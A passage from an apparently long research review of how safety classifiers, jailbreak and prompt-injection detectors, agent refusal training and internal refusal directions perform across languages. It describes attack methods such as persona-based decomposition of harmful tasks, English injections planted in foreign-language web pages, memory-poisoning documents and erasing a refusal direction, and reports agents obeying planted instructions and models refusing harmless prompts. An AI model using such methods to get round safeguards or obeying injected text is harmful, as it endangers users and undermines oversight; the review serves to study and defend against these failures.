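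| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Almost every model did much worse outside English. PolyGuard is an exception, but its scores are low throughout. Its F1 is always below 67, the score a classifier would get by flagging every conversation if half of them break a rule, as the design intended.

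NeMoGuard, Llama Guard and PolyGuard come with fixed categories of harm, and a conversation can break a local rule about health advice without fitting any of them. This mismatch partly explains their poor English scores. It also makes specialised training look less effective than it is when Llama Guard is compared with Llama 3.1, which has the same number of parameters. On the general prompts of SEA-SafeguardBench, where the categories do apply, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 90.4 AUPRC in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 83.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

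OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models can take written rules, so they allow a fairer comparison with general-purpose models of the same size. When both the rules and the conversations were in an African language, the 20B classifier scored higher than its general-purpose counterpart (78.3 against 75.4), but the 120B one scored much lower (52.0 against 64.6). Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training made the larger classifier too dependent on English patterns of harm. The middle column of the table points to a narrower problem with translating the rules. When the rules stayed in English, the 120B classifier scored slightly higher than its counterpart on African-language conversations (81.5 against 80.3).

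Keeping the rules in English worked better than translating them for 11 of the 15 models tested. This may be partly because machine translation handled the rules much less well than the conversations. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, Igbo conversations averaged 92 and Igbo rules 43. The researchers discarded every pair in which either part scored below 70, leaving 98 of the 388 Igbo pairs and 39 of the 144 Nyanja pairs. The remaining pairs are the ones Google Translate handled best, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20 in only four of the ten languages. Real conversations in Igbo could be considerably harder for these models.

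### What each kind of error costs speakers

When a classifier misses a harmful prompt, the next defence is the model's refusal training, which is often weaker in the same languages as the classifier. A false alarm stops someone from getting an answer to an ordinary question. This does the most harm to people who cannot switch to English, and bilingual users may learn to stop using their own language.

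Sabadin and colleagues describe people in these two situations as unprotected and silenced. They cite two social media cases where missed harm had grave consequences. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that, before 2018, the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Neither case involved a chatbot's safety classifier, but both show what weak moderation in a local language can lead to.

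Speakers of the same language can face both more false alarms and more missed harm. Sabadin and colleagues tested classifiers in 11 languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless statements, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with less than 6% in every other language except Hindi in Latin letters.

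A larger classifier didn't solve the problem either. Moving from the 0.6B to the 8B version of Qwen3Guard raised the AUC in English from 0.73 to 0.84, but in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. The larger version missed 77% of the hateful statements in that form of Hindi and 9% in English. The tests use short template sentences, and the classifiers were built mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection systems, although they tested none of its products.

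When a test set is small, chance alone can make a classifier look much worse in one language than in others. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages. With 400 cases per language, the gap would be about 5 points. AfriGuard has roughly 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, enough to make large differences believable. UbuntuGuard's highest error rate, 44% in Nyanja, comes from only 39 test items, so it is weak evidence that Nyanja speakers are worse off than speakers of Luganda (42%) or even isiZulu (32%).

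## Tests of injection detectors and tool-using agents

There is much less evidence about prompt injection across languages than about refusals. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with nine earlier prompt injection benchmarks, only two of which include multilingual cases.

The existing tests also measure different abilities. Some cover jailbreak detectors, which screen the user's own message, and some cover injection detectors. Others use no detector and check whether an agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a browser) follows instructions it should ignore or refuse.

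A model can be good at detecting injections and still follow them when it carries out a task. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify web pages and, separately, carry out a user's task on the same pages. The models followed planted instructions in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. A high detection score in Hindi would therefore be weak evidence that a model ignores Hindi injections during a task.

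### Jailbreak detection in eleven languages

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, built a jailbreak detector called MLJailDe and compared it with 14 alternatives. They tested them in English, seven South Asian languages (Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu), Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate 60 English prompts, 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless, into the other languages, and people checked the translations. The full test set had 330 prompts of each type.

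These are some of the results for all 11 languages together. The counts follow from the published recall and precision.

| | Recall | Precision | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 28.5% | 95.0% | 236 | 5 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 95.1% | 156 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 99.7% | 91.6% | 1 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (prompted) | 100% | 85.5% | 0 | 56 |
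| MLJailDe | 97.3% | 99.7% | 9 | 1 |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small detector that Meta trained on English and non-English attacks. It was tested on 30 jailbreaks in English and 300 in ten other languages, and it missed nearly half of them. Its recall outside English was between 48% (144 of 300), if it caught every English jailbreak, and 58%, if it caught none. It was probably close to 48%, because Jiang and colleagues report that most of the weaker detectors did well in English and much worse in the other languages. Javanese was generally the easiest of the ten. The prompted GPT and Claude models performed about equally well in every language.

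OpenAI Moderation's low recall is less surprising, since it looks for harmful content and not for attempts to get around safeguards.

**Translated training data.** Jiang and colleagues started with 540 English training prompts. A language model translated each one into the ten other languages, three times per language, then translated each result back into English. They kept a translation only if the back-translation matched the original. A translated jailbreak also had to draw a harmful answer, and a translated harmless prompt had to get much the same answer as the original. This left 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts, including the English ones.

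Adding the translations greatly improved recall for most models:

| | Trained on English only | With filtered translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.1% | 93.6% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 47.3% | 97.0% |
| DeBERTa, MLJailDe's method | 10.6% | 97.3% |

The 10.6% in the last row overstates the weakness of English-only training. DeBERTa, the small language model on which MLJailDe is based, reached 47.3% when trained on the same English prompts with an ordinary method. MLJailDe's training method therefore seems to make an English-only detector worse in other languages.

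That method combines ordinary classification with a second objective, which pulls all jailbreaks together in the model's internal representation, whatever their language, and pushes them away from harmless prompts. For a jailbreak with similarity $s_+$ to another jailbreak and $s_-$ to a harmless prompt, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/0.1}}{e^{s_+/0.1} + e^{s_-/0.1}}.$$

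In an invented example, an English jailbreak has a similarity of 0.9 to its Tamil translation and 0.8 to a harmless English question, which gives a loss of 0.31. If training lowers the similarity to the harmless question to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.002. If the training prompts are all in English, nothing in this objective moves the Tamil version closer to the English one.

The benefit of this objective is hard to separate from chance. Ordinary training with the filtered translations gave an F1 of 96.8%, while MLJailDe averaged 97.3% over five runs. Its headline F1 of 98.5% matches the best of those runs. It is also the highest score that any stage of training reached on the test prompts, so Jiang and colleagues may have chosen the version that happened to score best on them.

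Filtering the translations had a smaller effect than adding them. A detector trained on unfiltered translations had a recall of 98.5%, compared with 97.3% with filtering, but raised 17 false alarms instead of one. In the other four runs, the filtered version raised between five and ten false alarms, so filtering probably reduces them by less than the drop from 17 to one suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also removed one language at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that language. The detector did worst on Burmese, catching 25 of 30 jailbreaks and raising two false alarms. In each of the other nine languages, it caught at least 28 and raised no false alarms. When they removed three to six languages at once, recall stayed above 94%.

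This is impressive, but most of the languages have a relative in the set. For example, a detector that wasn't trained on Gujarati was still trained on Marathi. Swahili has no close relative among the ten, however, and the detector caught 29 of the 30 Swahili jailbreaks.

The detector may also rely on cues that survive translation but don't reflect meaning, such as length. Jailbreaks are often long role-play scripts, while ordinary questions tend to be short, and this difference remains when both are translated into Burmese. Testing the detector on jailbreaks and harmless prompts of similar length would show how much it relies on length.

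A multilingual version of DeBERTa did better as the base model than the standard version, catching all 330 jailbreaks with three false alarms. Flan-T5, which has a different architecture, had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.0%. The choice of base model therefore mattered less than the translated training data, at least among these three.

All of these results concern jailbreaks, where the attack makes up most of the message. An injection may be a single sentence in a long web page, so a detector that does well on jailbreaks could still miss it.

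### Injections found on live websites

BrowseSafe++ is much closer to how injection happens in practice. Researchers from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities collected pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Of the injections, 32,187 come from live websites and the rest from an earlier benchmark.

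Both pages in a pair are in the same language and cover the same subject, so a detector can't score well just by flagging pages in Russian, for example.

In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it. The most common mismatch is an English injection on a page in another language. A Hindi speaker may therefore be at risk mainly from English instructions, which a detector trained on English should be able to recognise if the surrounding Hindi doesn't interfere.

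The sudden switch to English could also help a detector in these pairs. A detector that learned to treat the switch itself as suspicious would do well on the benchmark but flag harmless pages that mix languages. Measuring false positives separately on mixed-language pages would show whether this happens.

**Few injections outside English.** The test set has 9,175 pairs. These are the numbers of injections in some of the languages:

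| Language | Injections in the test set |
|---|---|
| English | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 314 |
| French | 158 |
| Portuguese | 147 |
| Russian | 123 |
| German | 92 |
| Chinese | 73 |
| Arabic | 16 |
| Hindi | 4 |
| Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili | 0 |

Chen and colleagues report no scores by language, and the overall scores are a poor measure of performance in languages other than English. A detector that caught every English injection and missed all the others would still have a recall of 91%. Missing all 16 Arabic injections would lower a detector's recall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

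Scores by language would also be very uncertain for languages with few examples. If a detector caught 12 of the 16 Arabic injections, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%.

The published scores are still useful for English. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that, given a page's HTML code, reached an F1 of 98.3 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models (about 91), but wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless pages.

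The small numbers may partly reflect what attackers write, but the researchers' method could also have missed some injections. The browser agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns. Three large models then voted twice each on every page, and the researchers kept only pages that received at least four of the six votes.

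The first step would usually have dropped injections in languages the classifier handled poorly. In a hypothetical example, the live web has 1,000 injections in English and 100 in Amharic, and the classifier flags 90% of the English ones and 20% of the Amharic ones. If every flagged page passed the later checks, the benchmark would contain 900 English injections and 20 Amharic ones, and Amharic's share would fall from 9% to 2%. A new detector that missed the same injections as the classifier would catch all 20 and appear to have perfect recall in Amharic, although it would miss 80 of the 100 on the live web.

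The text patterns could bring back some of the missing pages, but only in languages that the patterns cover.

The full benchmark is consistent with such a problem. It has 2,338 pages and 1,475 injections in Spanish, 365 pages and 18 injections in Hindi, and 39 pages and no injections in Bengali. But attackers may instead prefer English when they target Hindi or Bengali pages, since most models follow it well. To separate the two explanations, Hindi speakers would need to read a random sample of the pages that the classifier did not flag.

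### A detector for English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) report results for a second language, Bangla (Bengali). They machine-translated injection templates from an English benchmark into Bangla, then inserted the attacks into emails, tables, code and other documents, producing 1.43 million samples. The training and test sets used different categories of attack.

The paper's best detector combines a fine-tuned language model with statistics about short strings of characters. It reached an F1 of 92.1, but high scores are easy to get on this test set because most of the samples are attacks. The text reports about ten attacks for each harmless sample, whereas the published scores imply that 71% of the samples were attacks. At that share, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 83.3. The scores also imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless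 samples.

Its F1 differed by 5.2 points between English and Bangla. Another model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, had a gap of less than 0.1 points, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 93% of the harmless samples. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that a model can get a good parity score this way.

The detector was also tested as a defence for other models. When it flagged a document, the system added a security warning to the model's instructions. Averaged over seven models, the warnings cut the attack success rate by about a third in English, from 31.1% to 21.2%, and by just over a fifth in Bangla, from 26.0% to 20.2%. The gap between the two languages was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla.

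Muhtadi and Tazwar acknowledge that all the samples come from one set of templates, so results may be worse for human-written attacks. Machine translation could also have weakened the Bangla attacks or left traces that make them easier to detect. The results are evidence of a modest gap in one language on artificial attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Both detector tests above contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. Suppose that a detector sees 225 harmless inputs for every attack, catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. For each attack, it produces 0.95 correct alarms and 2.25 false ones on average, so its precision is

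$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 225 \times 0.01} \approx 30\%.$$

Seven in ten alarms would be false, even though both error rates look low. The ratio of 225 comes from Muhtadi and Tazwar, who present it as an estimate for real traffic but give no source. Before rebalancing, their data had the same ratio of attacks to harmless samples. The true ratio could be very different, and if attacks are rarer, precision will be even lower.

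The same calculation applies to Prompt Guard 2. Its 95% precision on the multilingual jailbreaks depended on a test set that was half attacks. It wrongly flagged nine of 330 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 225 harmless inputs per attack, its precision would be about 8%.

Small test sets are especially unhelpful for measuring false alarm rates. MLJailDe's single false alarm in 330 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. For one language with 30 harmless prompts, even a result of no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, which would make a detector unusable in practice.

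If a detector produces too many false alarms, its operator can raise the threshold for flagging. If the detector gives lower scores to attacks in some languages, those attacks would be the first to fall below the new threshold, leaving speakers of those languages less protected.

### How models respond to injections in other languages

Translating an injection can make it less effective. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test at Google DeepMind in which researchers took English injections generated by an automated attack and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. The injections were meant to make Gemini 2.0 send a user's passport number to an attacker. Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of them, especially those that had worked best in English.

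Part of this drop may have little to do with language. The automated attack had refined each injection's English wording against the same model, so almost any rewording, even in English, could make it less effective. Injections that had scored unusually high in English were also likely to score lower in a new test, while those that had scored near zero could hardly go down. Some of the weaker injections succeeded more often after translation, most of all in Chinese. Comparing the translations with English paraphrases would have separated the effect of language from that of new wording.

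All four languages also have plenty of training data. Shi and colleagues say they did not study other languages systematically, and their result can't be extended to Hausa or Burmese.

The models that Muhtadi and Tazwar tested show a similar pattern without the detector. The average attack success rate was 31.1% in English and 26.0% in Bangla, although attacks succeeded more often in Bangla on three of the seven models. The lower average could reflect the models' poor Bangla skills. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security.

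An injection written in English can work inside a document in another language. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied documents that trick an assistant into saving false information about its user, which can influence later conversations. In a test reported in an appendix, they translated the documents but left the attacks in English. The attacks succeeded between 66% and 99.5% of the time across six models without added defences. Chen and colleagues found that this combination was also the most common among the mismatched pages on live websites.

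### Agents that help with harmful requests

Agents can also do harm at their own users' request. This is misuse rather than prompt injection, so the relevant protection is refusal training. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested this training with an automated system called STING. One model invents an innocent-looking persona and divides a harmful task into steps. A second model requests the steps one at a time, in up to ten turns, and adapts when the agent refuses. Two more models judge whether the agent refused and whether it completed the step. If a plan fails, the system tries another, up to ten in all.

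The researchers used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. They tested three agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Success was not consistently higher in the languages with fewer resources.

To compare languages, they estimated a hazard ratio. This is the chance that the next plan succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, a 10% chance in English would become about 15%. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

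| | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

The bold intervals exclude 1, so those languages differ from English by more than chance would usually explain. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons, and there are five. GPT-5.1 had no clear differences, but its intervals are wide enough that an attack plan could be nearly twice as likely to succeed in Hindi as in English.

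Qwen's result in Telugu is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Talokar and colleagues found that the agent often chose the right tools for the harmful task but used them imperfectly, so the outcome did not count as a success. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for harmful actions, Qwen scored 71% in Telugu and 68% in English when the system tried up to five plans.

Talokar and colleagues checked two other explanations: that the agents were too weak in the other languages to do harm, and that the judges made mistakes. On harmless tasks, the agents scored about the same in every language. Qwen, for instance, scored 79% in English and 76% in Telugu. People reviewed 570 of the judges' decisions on refusals and 260 on completed steps, and found that both judges had a precision of at least 98% and a recall of at least 93%. These figures combine all seven languages, so the judges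 could still be less accurate in one of them.

STING's results fit some of the earlier findings about chatbots. When Deng and colleagues added a strong jailbreak prompt to requests, most of the difference between high- and low-resource languages disappeared. A patient attacker with ten plans may have a similar effect. The choice of languages also matters, because STING included none like Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which had the highest attack success rates against GPT-4.

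Talokar and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, MAPS (Hofman and colleagues, 2025), as four sets of agent tasks translated into many languages. They report that, in contrast to their own results, both performance and security on MAPS were systematically worse outside English. Its security tasks came from Agent Security Bench, which covers more kinds of attack on agents than just harmful requests from users. The two studies therefore disagree about whether agents in general are less safe outside English, but not about any single kind of attack.

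Talokar and colleagues also tested three simple defences on Qwen3-Next. The first two are external filters, and the third is an instruction that tells the agent to act safely. The table gives the percentage by which each defence reduced harmful task completion:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | OpenAI Moderation | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 12.5 | 38.9 |
| Chinese | 2.4 | 12.0 | 38.2 |
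| French | 0.3 | 17.2 | 34.8 |
| Ukrainian | 0.4 | 10.8 | 33.3 |
| Hindi | 0.8 | 7.7 | 40.5 |
| Urdu | 0.1 | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Telugu | 0 | 2.4 | 36.7 |

OpenAI's filter was five times as effective in English as in Telugu. Prompt Guard 2 had very little effect in any language, perhaps because STING's messages look like ordinary requests and contain few of the phrases typical of jailbreaks. The safety instruction worked about equally well in every language, but it lowered the agent's scores on harmless tasks by nearly 6%. So an agent can be about as easy to misuse in Telugu as in English, while its filters work much less well in Telugu.

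## Evidence from inside the models

Refusal tests can't show whether a model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. A model that failed to recognise the harm probably needs more training in Yoruba, while one that recognised it might only need an adjustment to whatever triggers refusal.

Researchers can study refusal in open-weight models by examining their activations, the several thousand numbers that each layer produces for every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that each of 13 open chat models has a single direction in its activations that controls refusal. Erasing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

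*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction can make it represent a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing how harmful the model represents the request to be. In principle, a model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

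### The harmfulness direction

Researchers calculate the harmfulness direction $v$ by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then scaling the result to length 1. Ifebi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction in much the same way, but from different groups of prompts.

The harmfulness score of a new prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ is its projection onto this direction, $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$.

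Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. In English, the harmful prompts average (5, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (5, 3) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. These are the scores for eight invented prompts:

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
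| English, harmless | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| English, harmless | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| Yoruba, harmful | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| Yoruba, harmful | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Yoruba, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Yoruba, harmless | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. It then refuses both harmful prompts in English and neither in Yoruba. Yet the harmful prompts score higher than the harmless ones in both languages, so the AUC is a perfect 1 in each. To refuse both harmful Yoruba prompts, the model would need a threshold below 2.6. It would then also refuse the harmless English prompt that scores 3.2, so each language in this example needs its own threshold.

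If the scores for harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts overlapped completely, no threshold could separate them, and the failure would be one of recognition, at least along this direction.

### Separation without refusal

Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took PolyRefuse, the set of translated requests from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, and used Google Translate to extend it from 14 languages to 23. The test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each response was a refusal.

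The drop in refusals of harmful prompts mentioned earlier, from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, comes from this test. The rate for medium-resource languages was 78.9%, and the models refused just under 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Harmful prompts refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
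|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |

In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. In Amharic, it refused about 5% of each.

The team then calculated a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing it from the middle-layer activations cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero for Qwen and below 15% for the other two models. The direction therefore affects behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it.

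In the low-resource languages, the same direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some where the model rarely refused. But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted down, as in the Yoruba rows of the invented example. When the team added the direction back in increasing amounts, refusals in low-resource languages rose, but they peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages.

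That last result is weak evidence of recognition, because adding enough of a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless prompts too. It does show that the models can still refuse in these languages, but the AUC is better evidence of recognition.

Even the AUC is ambiguous. Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction, but they calculate it the way Arditi and colleagues calculate a refusal direction, and they chose the layer where removing it reduced refusals most. A slightly raised score for a harmful Amharic prompt might equally reflect a faint tendency to refuse or a recognition of harm. Either way, some information about harm has reached that layer. The paper's title attributes the failures to action instead of representation, but in the conclusion Aziz and colleagues claim only that many of the failures can't be explained by a complete absence of information about harm.

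### Steering with a few examples per language

If the scores have only shifted, a handful of examples in each language should be enough to find the new threshold. Aziz and colleagues built a remedy on this idea, which works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the activations along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. It trains on prompts in those languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
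2. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations, which pushes the model towards refusing.
3. If the classifier labels it harmless, the system removes the direction, which makes a refusal less likely.

The model's weights stay the same, and responses take at most about 2% longer. The team compared this with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, retrained on the same data. Selectivity is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. These are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages:

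| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The unmodified models did at least as well as both baselines, so the most useful comparison is between 34.0 and 54.5. The 6.8 for AdaSteer understates its selectivity, which averages about 29 with the vectors its developers released.

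Most of the improvement for Qwen and Gemma came without any examples in the target language. But Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 when the classifier had trained only on high-resource languages, then rose to 41.5 with the 64 extra prompts. A developer couldn't assume that a threshold from English and German would carry over to Khmer.

The remaining failures also differ between models. Either the classifier missed the harmful prompt, or it caught the prompt and the system added the direction, but the model still did not refuse. The second kind made up 6% of the remaining failures for Gemma, 50% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of harmful prompts, but more than half of all harmful prompts drew no refusal even with a correct label and the added direction.

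Many of those failures may be incidental non-assistance, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant responses as non-refusals. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read responses from the same Qwen model and reported severely corrupted Amharic script, which would garble refusals too.

The team also steered the models on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama, so the remedy works on more than machine-translated text.

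### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They differ from the harmful prompts in topic and wording as well as in harm, so any of these differences could produce a high AUC. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 in their version of the easy comparison, which also uses Alpaca.

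For a harder comparison, they used XSTest, a collection that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones in similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.53 there, close to chance. They trained a probe on the English prompts, then tested it on translations into nine languages. These are the AUCs for some of them:

| | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
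|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that recognition appears intact only when the harmless prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones. The evidence is strong for Amharic, where the probe could barely separate harmful from harmless prompts in either model. In Swahili and Telugu, the probe still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one nearly four times out of five, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared.

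(The paper describes the 200 prompts in its harmful group as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. XSTest contains exactly 200 unsafe prompts, so this is probably a slip in the text and not a flaw in the experiment.)

Poor translation is the main alternative explanation. In an XSTest pair, a single word can determine whether a prompt is safe, so mistranslating that word changes the correct label. Balani and Panda used a small, 600-million-parameter translation model and checked its output by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how many short strings of characters matched the originals. Telugu scored about the same as Vietnamese and Arabic, although the probe lost far more accuracy in Telugu. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but native speakers would need to check the pairs because a measure of overall overlap could easily miss one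 crucial word per prompt.

The probe was also tested on translations of the prompts it was trained on. It could do well in French just because the model represents a French sentence much like its English original. Its failure in Amharic may then reflect the model's poor comprehension of Amharic in general, rather than a problem specific to harm.

Ifebi and colleagues trained probes within each language. Even when the harmless prompts closely matched the harmful ones, these probes still detected harm well in Swahili, though not in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In Swahili, information about harm may be present but lie along a somewhat different direction from the English one.

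The weakness also appears outside low-resource languages. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested harmfulness probes on 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, but did not compare languages. The probes' AUC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. They had learned to detect risky topics more than harmful intentions.

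This matters for the steering remedy because its 12.7% refusal rate for harmless prompts comes from Alpaca instructions, which few people would mistake for harmful. A Swahili speaker who asks how to kill weeds, or which medicines are dangerous together, might be refused much more often. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier on other collections of harmful prompts, but the harmless prompts in those tests also came from PolyRefuse.

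### Whether languages share a direction

The remedy also assumes that a direction from high-resource languages works in others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* supports this for languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in the other well-protected languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B partly repaired its weak refusal in Yoruba, cutting compliance from 58% to 28%.

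If languages share a refusal direction, why do translated requests still get through? The paper blames weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, which it measures with the silhouette score. For each prompt, this compares the average distance $a$ to prompts in its own group with the average distance $b$ to prompts in the other group:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

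A prompt 8 units from its own group and 10 from the other has a silhouette score of 0.2. English had the highest average score in all three models, but the scores don't track safety among the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5 7B.

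Weak clustering is compatible with the high AUCs. The silhouette uses distances across thousands of dimensions, many of which reflect topic or wording, while the AUC uses a single direction. Two groups can overlap in most dimensions and still separate along one direction. A model may therefore recognise harm even where clustering is weak, though a high AUC doesn't show that it recognises harm as clearly as it does in English.

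The universality result also depends partly on how the researchers chose their prompts. Before calculating a direction for each language, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. The result therefore shows that refusals look alike across languages when they happen, but it provides less evidence about harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

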